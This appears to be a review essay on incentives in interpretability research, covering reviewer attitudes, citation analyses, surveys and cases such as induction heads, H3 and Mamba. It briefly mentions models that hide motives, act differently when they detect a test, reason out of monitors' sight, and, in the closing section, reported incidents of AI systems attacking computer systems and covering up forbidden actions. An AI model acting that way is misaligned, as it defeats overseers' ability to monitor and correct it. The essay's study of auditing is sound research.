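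Suh and colleagues found that of 237 relevant papers whose abstracts suggested tests with people, 109 had none. Of the other 128, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many evaluations, participants did little more than say whether they found the output explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse explanation. People could answer yes to such questions and still miss a hidden fault, so more user studies of this kind wouldn't necessarily mean more auditing.

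### What reviewers object to

Direct evidence of what reviewers want is limited. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to an ICML 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This suggests that some reviewers look for usefulness.

The figure overstates how often individual reviewers objected, because one objection was enough to flag a paper. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, each reviewer would have to object to only about 8% of papers to produce it. The workshop's theme also invited this objection, so reviewers for the main conference may raise it less often. The organisers did not necessarily reject the flagged papers.

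The figure also doesn't show what kind of usefulness the reviewers had in mind. Orgad and colleagues' definition of actionable research covers gains in performance as well as safety. Two reviewers might flag the same paper for different reasons, one because it didn't improve a segmentation model and the other because it didn't help anyone find a backdoor.

### Reviewing claims after publication

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (June 2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues called for a system of continuous review alongside ordinary peer review. By "auditing" they mean checking research claims, not checking models for hidden faults. Their main example is the dispute over how small networks learn certain algebraic operations, in which both competing explanations had passed peer review.

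The proposed system has three parts:

1. On a shared website, researchers would post replications, criticisms, negative results and unfinished experiments, and others could comment on them or continue them at any time.
2. Users would turn lessons from these discussions into guidelines, each with its own page where people could argue for or against it using evidence.
3. Software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on.

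Suppose a paper claims that a circuit performs a task, based on replacing activations with those from an altered prompt. The result can depend on the choice of altered prompt. If a later replication found that the circuit disappeared with other altered prompts, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert people who were following it. AI agents would help trace long chains of claims, and people would check the agents' work.

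Lan and colleagues recognise that this kind of checking currently brings little prestige. They hope public records of people's reviews and partial contributions would help careers, much as a record of open-source programming does. They also answer the objection that practical success is evidence enough. If a method steers a model well, they reply, someone still has to define "well" and check whether the benchmark represents real use. Yang and colleagues, for example, found a gap between model editing scores and ordinary use.

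The system has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues present it as an experiment. Barez and colleagues mention a call for such a shared platform in their survey, but this isn't independent support, since Barez also co-wrote the proposal.

Its effect on the choice between task scores and auditing would probably be indirect. The sample guidelines include testing on random data, running a method on a randomised model, and following up a probe with an intervention, all of which apply as easily to a paper on segmentation as to one on sabotage. Credit for negative results might matter more, because an audit that finds no hidden faults in a model is a negative result, which is hard to publish at a conference even if the search was thorough.

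## Who cites interpretability research, and what researchers say it is for

Conference reviewers decide which papers to accept, and other researchers decide which of those papers to build on. If the field mainly rewards task scores, we would expect researchers to cite interpretability papers mostly when they use the methods or try to beat the results. Citations can also give a rough idea of how much interpretability helps people trying to build better models.

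In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied who cites interpretability research and what people think of it. They were responding to the common criticism that interpretability has little effect on natural language processing because it rarely shows how to improve a model. They defined the field broadly, as work that aims for a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside, including studies of a model's limitations that never examine its activations.

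### A graph of 185,384 papers

Mosbach and colleagues started with 9,248 papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing. Adding the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them, gave a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. Both conferences have had a track for interpretability and analysis since 2020, so the researchers knew which recent conference papers belonged to it. For papers from elsewhere, they used a classifier that predicted the track from the title and abstract.

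Average citation counts are misleading because a few papers collect most of the citations. The study therefore used the Citation Success Index (CSI), which compares random pairs of papers from the same year. If $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the citation counts of random papers from groups $A$ and $B$, then

$$\mathrm{CSI}(A,B) = P(c_a > c_b).$$

Suppose three interpretability papers have 2, 5 and 40 citations, and three machine translation papers have 1, 4 and 100. The translation papers have the higher average, 35 against about 16, because of the paper with 100 citations. But if each interpretability paper is paired with each translation paper, the interpretability paper has more citations in five of the nine pairs, so the CSI is 5/9, or 56%.

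For 2023, a randomly chosen interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper. This is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean that neither group was ahead. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability.

Most of the citations came from outside the subfield, but the classifier overstates their share, because citations from interpretability papers it missed count as outside citations. In a check against papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found only 42% of the interpretability papers, though it was right about every paper it did label as interpretability. Mosbach and colleagues think the missed papers make their positive findings conservative, but they have the opposite effect on this one.

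The conclusion still holds for conference papers with a known track. These papers cited interpretability papers 2,283 times, and 846 of those citations (37%) came from other interpretability papers. Interpretability papers made up 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models, compared with 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis. Interpretability ranked near the middle of the tracks for the share of its citations that came from outside the track.

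### What the citing papers used it for

Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, labels citations by whether they give background, use a method or compare results. Researchers cited the most influential interpretability papers mostly for background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. They cited other highly cited papers mostly for their methods, as expected, since many of those papers introduced popular models and datasets.

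This is some evidence against the claim that readers reward interpretability papers for their scores. Researchers trying to beat a method's score normally have to cite it for comparison, and such citations were the rarest kind. Analysis was also the most common theme among the 50 most cited interpretability papers, appearing in 40% of them. At least in language processing before 2024, a paper could attract many readers by explaining something.

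Semantic Scholar also marks some citations as highly influential on the citing paper. Mosbach and colleagues found 456 papers outside interpretability that were highly influenced by at least one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Two of the researchers coded the themes of these 456 papers from their titles and abstracts. More than 33% proposed new methods, which Mosbach and colleagues present as a counterexample to the claim that interpretability doesn't influence improvements to models.

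The figure of a third may simply be the usual rate in this field, since 32% of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability also had a new method as a theme. Some of the influence had little to do with explaining models. For example, many papers that introduced methods for reducing bias cited two datasets of stereotypes, which counted as interpretability under the study's broad definition. A researcher who tests a method on such a dataset is using a benchmark, and the resulting model may be fairer without being more capable. Other examples are closer to a capability gain, such as papers that introduced new ways of prompting a model with worked examples and cited an analysis of why such examples help.

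The 50 most cited papers outside interpretability included those on the language model BART and on prefix-tuning, an efficient way to adapt a model to a task. Semantic Scholar marked 22 of the 50 as highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work in the field acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them. That suggests interpretability had a limited effect on the leading systems of the time, although 22 of 50 is a substantial number. To know whether a finding caused a particular design, one would have to trace the design's history.

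### What researchers say it is for

Between March and June 2024, Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in natural language processing, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. Only nine respondents said interpretability research had no effect on their work.

| Effect of interpretability on respondents' work | People who work on it | People who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
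| Changes how they think about models' abilities and limits | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Nearly all respondents (133) considered interpretability important. They could select several reasons, and the most common was understanding what models can and can't do (90%), followed by explaining models to users (66%), making models more trustworthy (59%) and improving their capabilities (50%). Improving capabilities is therefore a common motive but not the main one, and many people probably hold it alongside the others.

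The list of reasons also included "developing safety mechanisms". Mosbach and colleagues don't report how many people chose it, but they describe the four reasons above as the most popular, so probably no more than half did. None of the options mentioned looking for hidden faults. Someone who cared about that might have chosen understanding models' limits, but so might someone who wanted to know which benchmark questions a model gets wrong.

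Respondents were least convinced that interpretability helps with engineering large language models, for which 31% called it unimportant and 47% somewhat important. 72% considered it very important for work on bias and social effects, and 63% for work on reasoning and factual accuracy. Most agreed that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not that it would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than people who didn't, perhaps because they had read more of the ordinary papers as well as the famous ones.

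These answers give little support to the fear that interpretability was greatly speeding up language model development. But PhD students made up 41% of the sample, and only one respondent was a practitioner outside research, so few respondents were likely to know what helped companies build their largest models. People who already liked the topic may also have been more willing to answer.

Forty-two people wrote about what interpretability research lacked, and ten of them wanted a more unified understanding of models. The next most common complaints were that the work wasn't useful enough in practice, didn't improve models and didn't lead to action. Mosbach and colleagues recommend more actionable research, for example to make systems fairer, more efficient and more robust.

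Several respondents rejected measuring interpretability by its effect on the field. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Others objected that people often define usefulness and progress in terms of performance, and one blamed "extrinsic sociological factors in the broader field of AI" for this. Mosbach and colleagues sympathise, and say the field's current focus on performance may change.

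An earlier survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), asked people in natural language processing for their opinions and asked them to predict how others would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that benchmarks were useful. Researchers who act on this mistake might add a benchmark to a paper to satisfy reviewers who don't value it much either. The survey measured beliefs, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

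### What highly cited papers present as valuable

An emphasis on performance is common throughout machine learning. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined 100 of the most cited ICML and NeurIPS papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and recorded every property that a sentence presented as desirable.

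| Value | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Only 15% of the papers justified how the project connected to a need in society, and 68% mentioned no such need. Two of the 100 papers mentioned possible negative effects of the work, and one discussed them. Birhane and colleagues also observed that writers used words such as "progress" and "improvement" to mean higher accuracy, although the words could also refer to safer systems.

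Two annotators working on the same sentences agreed 87% of the time. Their agreement on which values a whole paper contained was only moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other annotators might therefore get some different percentages, but performance would probably still top the list.

Birhane and colleagues didn't compare highly cited papers with rarely cited ones, so their results don't show that claims about performance earn citations. If nearly every paper in machine learning emphasises performance, the most cited papers will too. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of this in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They used lists of words to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, and found that papers in computer vision and other AI subfields emphasised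 performance, generalizability and novelty. The ten values also included understanding a phenomenon. They left to future research whether any of the values were associated with citations.

Safety papers also depend heavily on automatic scores. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Interpretability was the largest safety topic, as in the July 2026 classification.

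| Method or evidence | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Neither the first row nor the last quite measures whether scores displace auditing, though they seem to support that argument. Automated metrics can include both the accuracy of a segmentation map and the rate at which a probe detects a lying model. Silva and Oduro chose the categories to find out whether safety research uses the kinds of evidence that have documented harm to Black communities, such as audits for discrimination. Those audits differ from searching a language model for a planted motive.

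### Two communities

Mosbach and colleagues' citation graph starts from papers at conferences where many safety-minded interpretability researchers weren't publishing. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, explain this by describing two communities that came to study the same models. Language-processing researchers had been publishing analyses of neural networks since at least 2016 and had their own workshop from 2018. The mechanistic interpretability community grew out of work on image models by Chris Olah and others at OpenAI. Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps.

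The second community turned to language models in 2021. Many of its members joined from outside the field because they believed these models threatened humanity's survival and that understanding them might reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use:

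1. research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model;
2. any research on a model's internals;
3. any research by the mechanistic interpretability community;
4. any interpretability research, especially on language models.

Under the third meaning, whether work counts as mechanistic depends on who did it. One popular guide to the field counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, even though ROME's causal tracing is based on activation patching.

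The citation graph therefore covers the older community much better than the one whose members were most worried about hidden faults. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed influential work on forums, on company blogs and at the main machine learning conferences. Their survey partly made up for this, because respondents could name any work that had influenced them.

The two communities also failed to cite each other. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the older community's workshop, complained that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines. So a missing citation can mean that someone unknowingly reinvented a method.

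Some people concerned about AI risk argued against publishing any interpretability research because they expected it to advance dangerous capabilities. If researchers followed this advice, citation data would omit the work they thought most likely to make models more capable. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't estimate how much work researchers withheld.

Their history also describes rewards unrelated to task scores. By 2024, charities concerned about AI risk had granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and students were eager to work on it. Many researchers from the older community began to use the label for their own work. Safety concerns could therefore attract money and people to a topic even while most of machine learning emphasised performance. The history doesn't show what the new arrivals then worked on, since a grant for interpretability could pay for an auditing experiment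 or a better steering method.

There is a similar divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on the two subjects and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. They used co-authorship because they considered citations a noisy and imperfect sign of how researchers had received an idea. The divide could matter for auditing because both groups want to make models less opaque, and a tool that reveals discrimination might also reveal other hidden faults.

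### The limits of citation evidence

*In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis* (2025) points out that citations often just acknowledge background work and reveal no influence. This is a particular problem for interpretability, whose most influential papers receive mostly background citations. A background citation to a study of attention heads might mean that the study suggested the new method, or just that someone added a sentence about related work.

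Ease of reading may also affect citation counts. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) found that the most cited tenth of NeurIPS papers scored as easier to read than the least cited tenth on 12 of 15 measures. The differences were small, about two points on the roughly 100-point Flesch scale, and may arise because better writers also do better research. But a clear paper with a memorable picture of how a model works could be cited often without helping anyone build or check a model.

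Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, tried to estimate what would have happened if a line of research had never appeared. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how papers on a topic changed after a breakthrough, then subtracted the change among other papers over the same period. For interpretability, the breakthrough was LIME, a 2016 method for explaining individual predictions. They estimated that interpretability had an average effect of 5.26% across six fields, compared with 16.35% for deep learning. The effect of interpretability was largest in computer vision, at 17.44%.

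This method works only if the two groups of papers would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and Ochiai and Matsuo found that in several cases the earlier trends were not parallel. It is also unclear what the percentages measure, because the paper describes the same deep learning figures as changes in publications in one place and as changes in citations between fields in another. The safest reading is that interpretability grew faster than other topics after 2016, but by a smaller margin than deep learning did after its 2012 breakthrough.

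Citations can also understate a method's influence. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) notes that researchers may cite only the software that implements a method, or stop citing the method once it is well known. Linear probes could be an example, since researchers can train one in a few lines of code without citing the work that introduced them.

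Citation counts are especially likely to miss auditing. Suppose a developer uses a probe to discover that a model behaves differently when it classifies a prompt as a test, and then changes the training data before release. This would be a clear success for safety, but it would add no citations unless somebody wrote a paper about it. By contrast, a researcher who improves on ROME's editing score will almost certainly publish the result and cite ROME.

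Reading the text around each citation would solve part of the problem. *In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis* introduced a set of 4,000 such passages, labelled by whether they show that the cited paper influenced the later work. A similar set for interpretability could record whether later researchers used a finding to raise a score, explain a result or look for a fault.

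## Cases in which interpretability findings improved models

The history of a particular design can sometimes show whether an interpretability finding improved a model, which citation counts can't. A gain counts as a capability externality only if the original researchers were trying to understand a model and someone else then used their finding to improve one. The gain matters less if developers would have achieved it anyway.

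### Induction heads

The case that people cite most often begins with a study at Anthropic that gave safety as its motive. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wanted to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up patterns from the text in front of it without any change to its weights. They argued that much of this ability may come from induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. Attention heads move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and this kind of copying takes two of them, in different layers. Suppose a story introduces Ada Brennick and later mentions "Ada" again:

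1. A head in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it. "Brennick" now carries the information that it followed "Ada".
2. When the model reaches the second "Ada", the induction head searches for a token that followed "Ada" and finds "Brennick".
3. The induction head copies that token forward, which makes "Brennick" more likely as the next word.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so the model doesn't need to have seen the name during training.

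Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training, at the same time as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. Changes to the architecture that shifted the timing of one also shifted the other. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed the induction heads from three somewhat larger models and tested them on made-up token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

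### The H3 architecture

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model (SSM) avoids this by reading the tokens in order and keeping a summary of fixed size. If $u_i$ is the input at step $i$ and $x_i$ the summary, the output $y_i$ is given by

$$x_i = Ax_{i-1} + Bu_i, \qquad y_i = Cx_i + Du_i.$$

State space models (SSMs) were good at audio but worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) used two small tasks that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In the first, a model has to recall which token came after a special marker. In the second, associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and has to give the number paired with a given letter.

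| Accuracy of two-layer models | Marker task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, an earlier SSM | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (GSS), another earlier SSM | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older SSMs were bad at remembering what followed a particular event and at comparing tokens. They designed the H3 layer to supply both abilities. It computes three signals from the input, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and combines them as

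$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The shift SSM remembers the last few tokens. If the token before "2" was "a", the inner multiplication lets "2" through to the diagonal SSM, which stores it. The outer multiplication releases it when "a" appears again. The shift SSM does much the same job as the earlier head in the Ada Brennick example.

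Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Without attention layers | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | – |
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

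An ordinary transformer of the same size, with attention in every layer, scored 20.6. Among models without attention, H3 beat the best older SSM by 3 points, a large gain, and the paper says the tasks motivated H3's design. But the version of H3 that beat the transformer had two attention layers, and GSS with two attention layers did almost as well. The finding therefore accounts for at most 0.2 points of H3's lead over the transformer.

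Some of the ideas in H3 were also available elsewhere. Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall task to a 2016 paper on neural networks' memory. They took the multiplications from linear attention, which approximates attention with less compute. A team that knew only the 2016 task could have noticed the same weakness, though the marker task made it much more obvious.

### From H3 to Mamba

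Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead developers, later developed Mamba, a more influential SSM, with Albert Gu. Their paper (Gu and Dao, 2023) again used an induction task, along with selective copying, in which a model has to remember certain tokens and ignore the filler between them.

They traced the remaining weakness to the fixed values of $A$, $B$ and $C$. Suppose the summary is a single number, with $A = 0.9$ and $B = 1$. If an important token with the value 1 comes before ten filler tokens with the value 0, only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ of it remains. The memory fades at this rate whatever the tokens are. Mamba instead computes its settings from each token. In the simplest case the summary becomes

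$$h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t,$$

where the gate $g_t$ depends on the current token $x_t$. If the model sets the gate to 0 for filler, the value 1 survives any amount of it.

This selection mechanism matters more than the design of the block around it, as a comparison of models with about 350 million parameters shows:

| Perplexity | H3's block | Mamba's block |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 10.34 | 10.56 |
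| Settings that depend on the token | 8.95 | 8.69 |

Selection lowers perplexity by 1.4 to 1.9 points, while changing the block moves it by less than 0.3. A model with H3's block and fixed settings solved selective copying 57% of the time, compared with 99.8% for Mamba. Gu and Dao say that H3's multiplications don't select anything, because they don't act along the sequence. The largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 63.3% on six standard tests. Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data, averaged 59.1% at that size and 61.7% with 6.9 billion parameters.

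Gu and Dao took a diagnostic task from interpretability, but their main idea, selection, had other sources. They prove that the gates of classical recurrent networks are a special case of selection, and note that earlier work on SSMs had tried limited versions. Designers had kept the settings fixed because this allowed a fast method of computing the model, which Mamba had to replace with a new algorithm for graphics processors. Somebody would therefore probably have built a selective SSM without knowing about induction heads, though perhaps later.

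Developers now use Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, in large models. The models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) have many Mamba-2 layers and only a few attention layers, because attention stores more as the text gets longer, while Mamba-2 stores a constant amount. The design keeps some attention layers because they route information between tokens more precisely. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) scales this design to 550 billion parameters, with 55 billion active at a time, and reports five times the throughput of other leading open models at similar accuracy. Some of this speed comes from other parts of the design.

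*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, credits H3 with closing most of the gap to attention before anyone introduced selection. A documented path therefore leads from a safety team's finding to a large modern model, but at each step the finding contributed less to the gain than other ideas did.

### Stray tokens and attention sinks

Vision transformers represent each patch of a picture with a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that some tokens, mostly from uninformative parts of the background, had unusually large vector lengths (norms). The researchers concluded that the models were reusing these tokens for internal computation. For example, the token for a patch of empty sky might hold information about the whole picture and no longer describe the sky.

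Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch of the image. According to *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), registers give a model somewhere to compute without overwriting the image tokens. With registers, the stray tokens disappeared. Among vision models trained without labels, the models with registers also set a new record on dense prediction tasks such as segmentation, which require a prediction for every part of an image.

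The diagnosis of stray tokens in vision transformers is a good example of a finding that led to a better model, but it is not much of an externality. The same team found and fixed the problem, and they described smoother maps for later visual processing as the most important result. Others would probably have done the same soon, since the stray tokens spoiled maps that other researchers wanted to use for finding objects. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later identified the neurons that create the stray tokens and removed the tokens from existing models, without retraining, by editing those neurons' activations.

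Language models show a similar pattern, called attention sinks, in which the first tokens of a text receive far more attention than their content warrants. The usual explanation is that a head's attention across all tokens must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant, the excess attention goes to the first tokens.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes multiplying each attention head's output by a gate that depends on the current token. A gate of 0.02 reduces that output to almost nothing, whichever tokens the head attends to. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, gating lowered the training loss and eliminated attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their relevance.

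Here the improvement mostly came before the interpretability finding, so this is not a clear second case of a finding about a model's internals leading to a new design. The paper's aim was to learn why gating improves performance, and it reports the loss of the sinks as a discovery made while comparing gates.

### Methods that aimed at performance

Some researchers deliberately use interpretability to improve models. Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability findings inspired representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which adapts a model by learning changes to its activations rather than its weights. In AxBench, a variant of ReFT came close to matching LoRA, which developers already had. ReFT therefore looks like a useful alternative, but that comparison gives little sign that it makes models more capable than they would otherwise be.

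Orgad and colleagues also describe a larger gain from influence functions, which estimate how each training example affected a model. In 2025, Agia and others used them to find demonstrations that were harming a robot's learning. Their aim was also to improve performance, and they matched or exceeded the best previous results with 33% of the original training data.

The most informative of these deliberate attempts compares an interpretability tool with a simple substitute. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, wanted to train CLIP to classify one set of photographs without getting worse at recognising sketches, artworks and other unusual images. They trained an SAE on the original model and added a penalty to the fine-tuning:

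$$\lambda_1\lVert \Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}(1-m_k)\,|s_k|.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the change in an image's representation, $\Delta s$ is the change in its $p$ SAE features, and $W_d$ is the matrix that turns features back into a representation. The first term discourages changes that the SAE can't express. In the second, $s_k$ is the new value of feature $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the feature was active before fine-tuning and 0 if not, so the term penalizes using new features but not changing the strength of old ones. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the two penalties. In one example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. The fine-tuned model still had its "schooner" feature but gave more weight to "pirate ship".

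| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on four altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Averaging the old and new weights (WiSE-FT) | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Plain penalty on any change ($L_2$) | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE penalty | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The plain penalty improves on ordinary fine-tuning by 5.4 points without an SAE, compared with 5.5 points with the SAE. If the table had no row for the plain penalty, a reader could credit the SAE with the full 5.5 points. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage over direct penalties is marginal.

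The SAE did better on iWildCam, a harder dataset, scoring 38.1 on unfamiliar data compared with 34.7 for the plain penalty. But the SAE's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 across runs, and a rival method without an SAE reached 37.1. On another difficult dataset, the SAE and the plain penalty tied.

The same experiment may be useful for auditing. After ordinary fine-tuning, the SAE trained on the original CLIP could no longer reconstruct the model's representations, so an auditor would have needed a new one. With the SAE penalty, the original SAE still worked almost as well as before. It worked equally well with the plain penalty, so this benefit didn't depend on using the SAE in the penalty either.

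ConceptAttention doesn't belong among these cases, since it produces segmentation maps and leaves Flux's own images unchanged.

### The dispute over side effects

Before people in AI safety began to discuss the H3 architecture in 2023, the fear that interpretability would speed up AI was mostly theoretical. The people who raised concerns about H3 were worried by the evidence that understanding a model could help people build a stronger one. They didn't expect H3 itself to matter much, and doubted that this type of architecture would become the best available. Some still concluded that researchers should keep much good interpretability work private, although they admitted that this would slow the field down.

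The more general argument is that a finding that could serve either capabilities or alignment will probably serve capabilities first, because more people work on capabilities and alignment is harder. For example, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a simplified transformer, the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length. This helps explain how an ability emerges, and it might also help someone choose how to train for it.

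However, a new finding may help safety more than capabilities, even though capabilities are easy to improve. Developers who already have many ways to make a model better may gain little from one more, but a single method that detects deception could be very valuable if safety researchers have no good one. Mamba's history fits the point about developers, because recurrent gates offered another route to the same idea.

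People who feared that interpretability research would improve capabilities often recommended narrower work, aimed at a model's values or at a particular danger. Defenders of broad research answered that it can reveal problems nobody knew to look for. Olsson and colleagues' research was broad, and designers of state space models (SSMs) could use its general explanation of in-context learning. A study of how one model conceals a motive would have helped them much less.

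Others replied that research on transparency had produced almost no capability gains. They proposed measuring both general accuracy and a safety score for each method, and counting a capability externality only where general accuracy rises. By that test, model editing has no externality so far, since thousands of edits damage a model's general knowledge. The test works less well for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues didn't improve any model, so measuring their models would have shown no gain, and the effect appeared months later in another group's architecture.

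Sceptics also argued that clever additions to neural networks rarely survive once developers train larger models. This was a reasonable expectation in 2023, but Mamba has survived in Nemotron 3 Ultra, so at least one design inspired by interpretability has lasted. The evidence still fits the view that interpretability has led to no large improvement that wouldn't have happened anyway.

That record offers limited reassurance about the future. If one finding in 200 led to a major advance, a review of 50 random findings would have about a 78% chance of including none. The cases people discuss aren't random. They became known because someone claimed an improvement, which makes the small gains among them stronger evidence that large gains are rare. But if interpretability changed how developers think, there would be little record of it. Some people believe that Chris Olah's explanations of neural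 networks improved many engineers' judgement, much as a good mathematics textbook might. Others doubt it and say the most useful intuitions came from elsewhere. Potts wrote in 2025 that the number of success stories in interpretability was rising fast, so the older record may also become a poor guide.

### The rocket analogy

Even if the gains so far are small, the hope of larger ones could attract money and people. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* compares interpretability to the American space programme, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket at a chosen place on the Moon required technology very similar to that for landing one on a Soviet city. Engineers could believe they were working for science while the government also had a military reason to pay them.

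The essay suggests that AI companies support interpretability for a similar reason. Someone who can see inside a model can notice where it is inefficient and fix it. Safety researchers would then be building tools to improve products while believing they were reducing the danger. The essay advises them to ask who will cite their work rather than whether they can imagine a good use for it.

Hyena, a successor to H3, is a weak example of interpretability improving a model. Its developers said that tests from mechanistic interpretability had informed the design, but in Gu and Dao's experiments it had almost the same perplexity as H3 (10.24 against 10.30) and solved selective copying only 30% of the time. Mamba is a better example.

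One reply to the streetlight analogy is that interpretability is popular because people can make progress on it. A researcher can define a small project, get results quickly and show them to others. Many alignment problems offer none of this, and working on them can be miserable. On this view, the field is still working where progress is easiest rather than where it is most needed, but capability incentives are not needed to explain why. Training models on human feedback has improved AI products far more than interpretability has, so a company interested only in performance would have had better uses for its money.

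Olah's influence could be real without explaining why companies fund interpretability. If interpretability improves AI mainly by giving everyone better intuitions, competitors benefit too, and companies usually underinvest in such work. Defenders of the analogy answer that successful companies often make investments that take years to pay off. In a later comment on the essay, its author still endorsed the main claim but accepted that other explanations had merit. For example, interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine learning jobs, and AI companies find it easy to judge because it resembles work they already do.

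The technical cases fit the tractability explanation better. A company that funded interpretability to improve its models would have gained little from SAE fine-tuning, and H3 and Mamba came from university researchers who could read Anthropic's findings for free.

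## How AI companies direct and use interpretability work

Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own websites, so conference reviewers have little say in what its researchers study. In December 2026 the company's interpretability team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

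Developers mostly monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey expects this to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also have more incidents to examine, including AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and they want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

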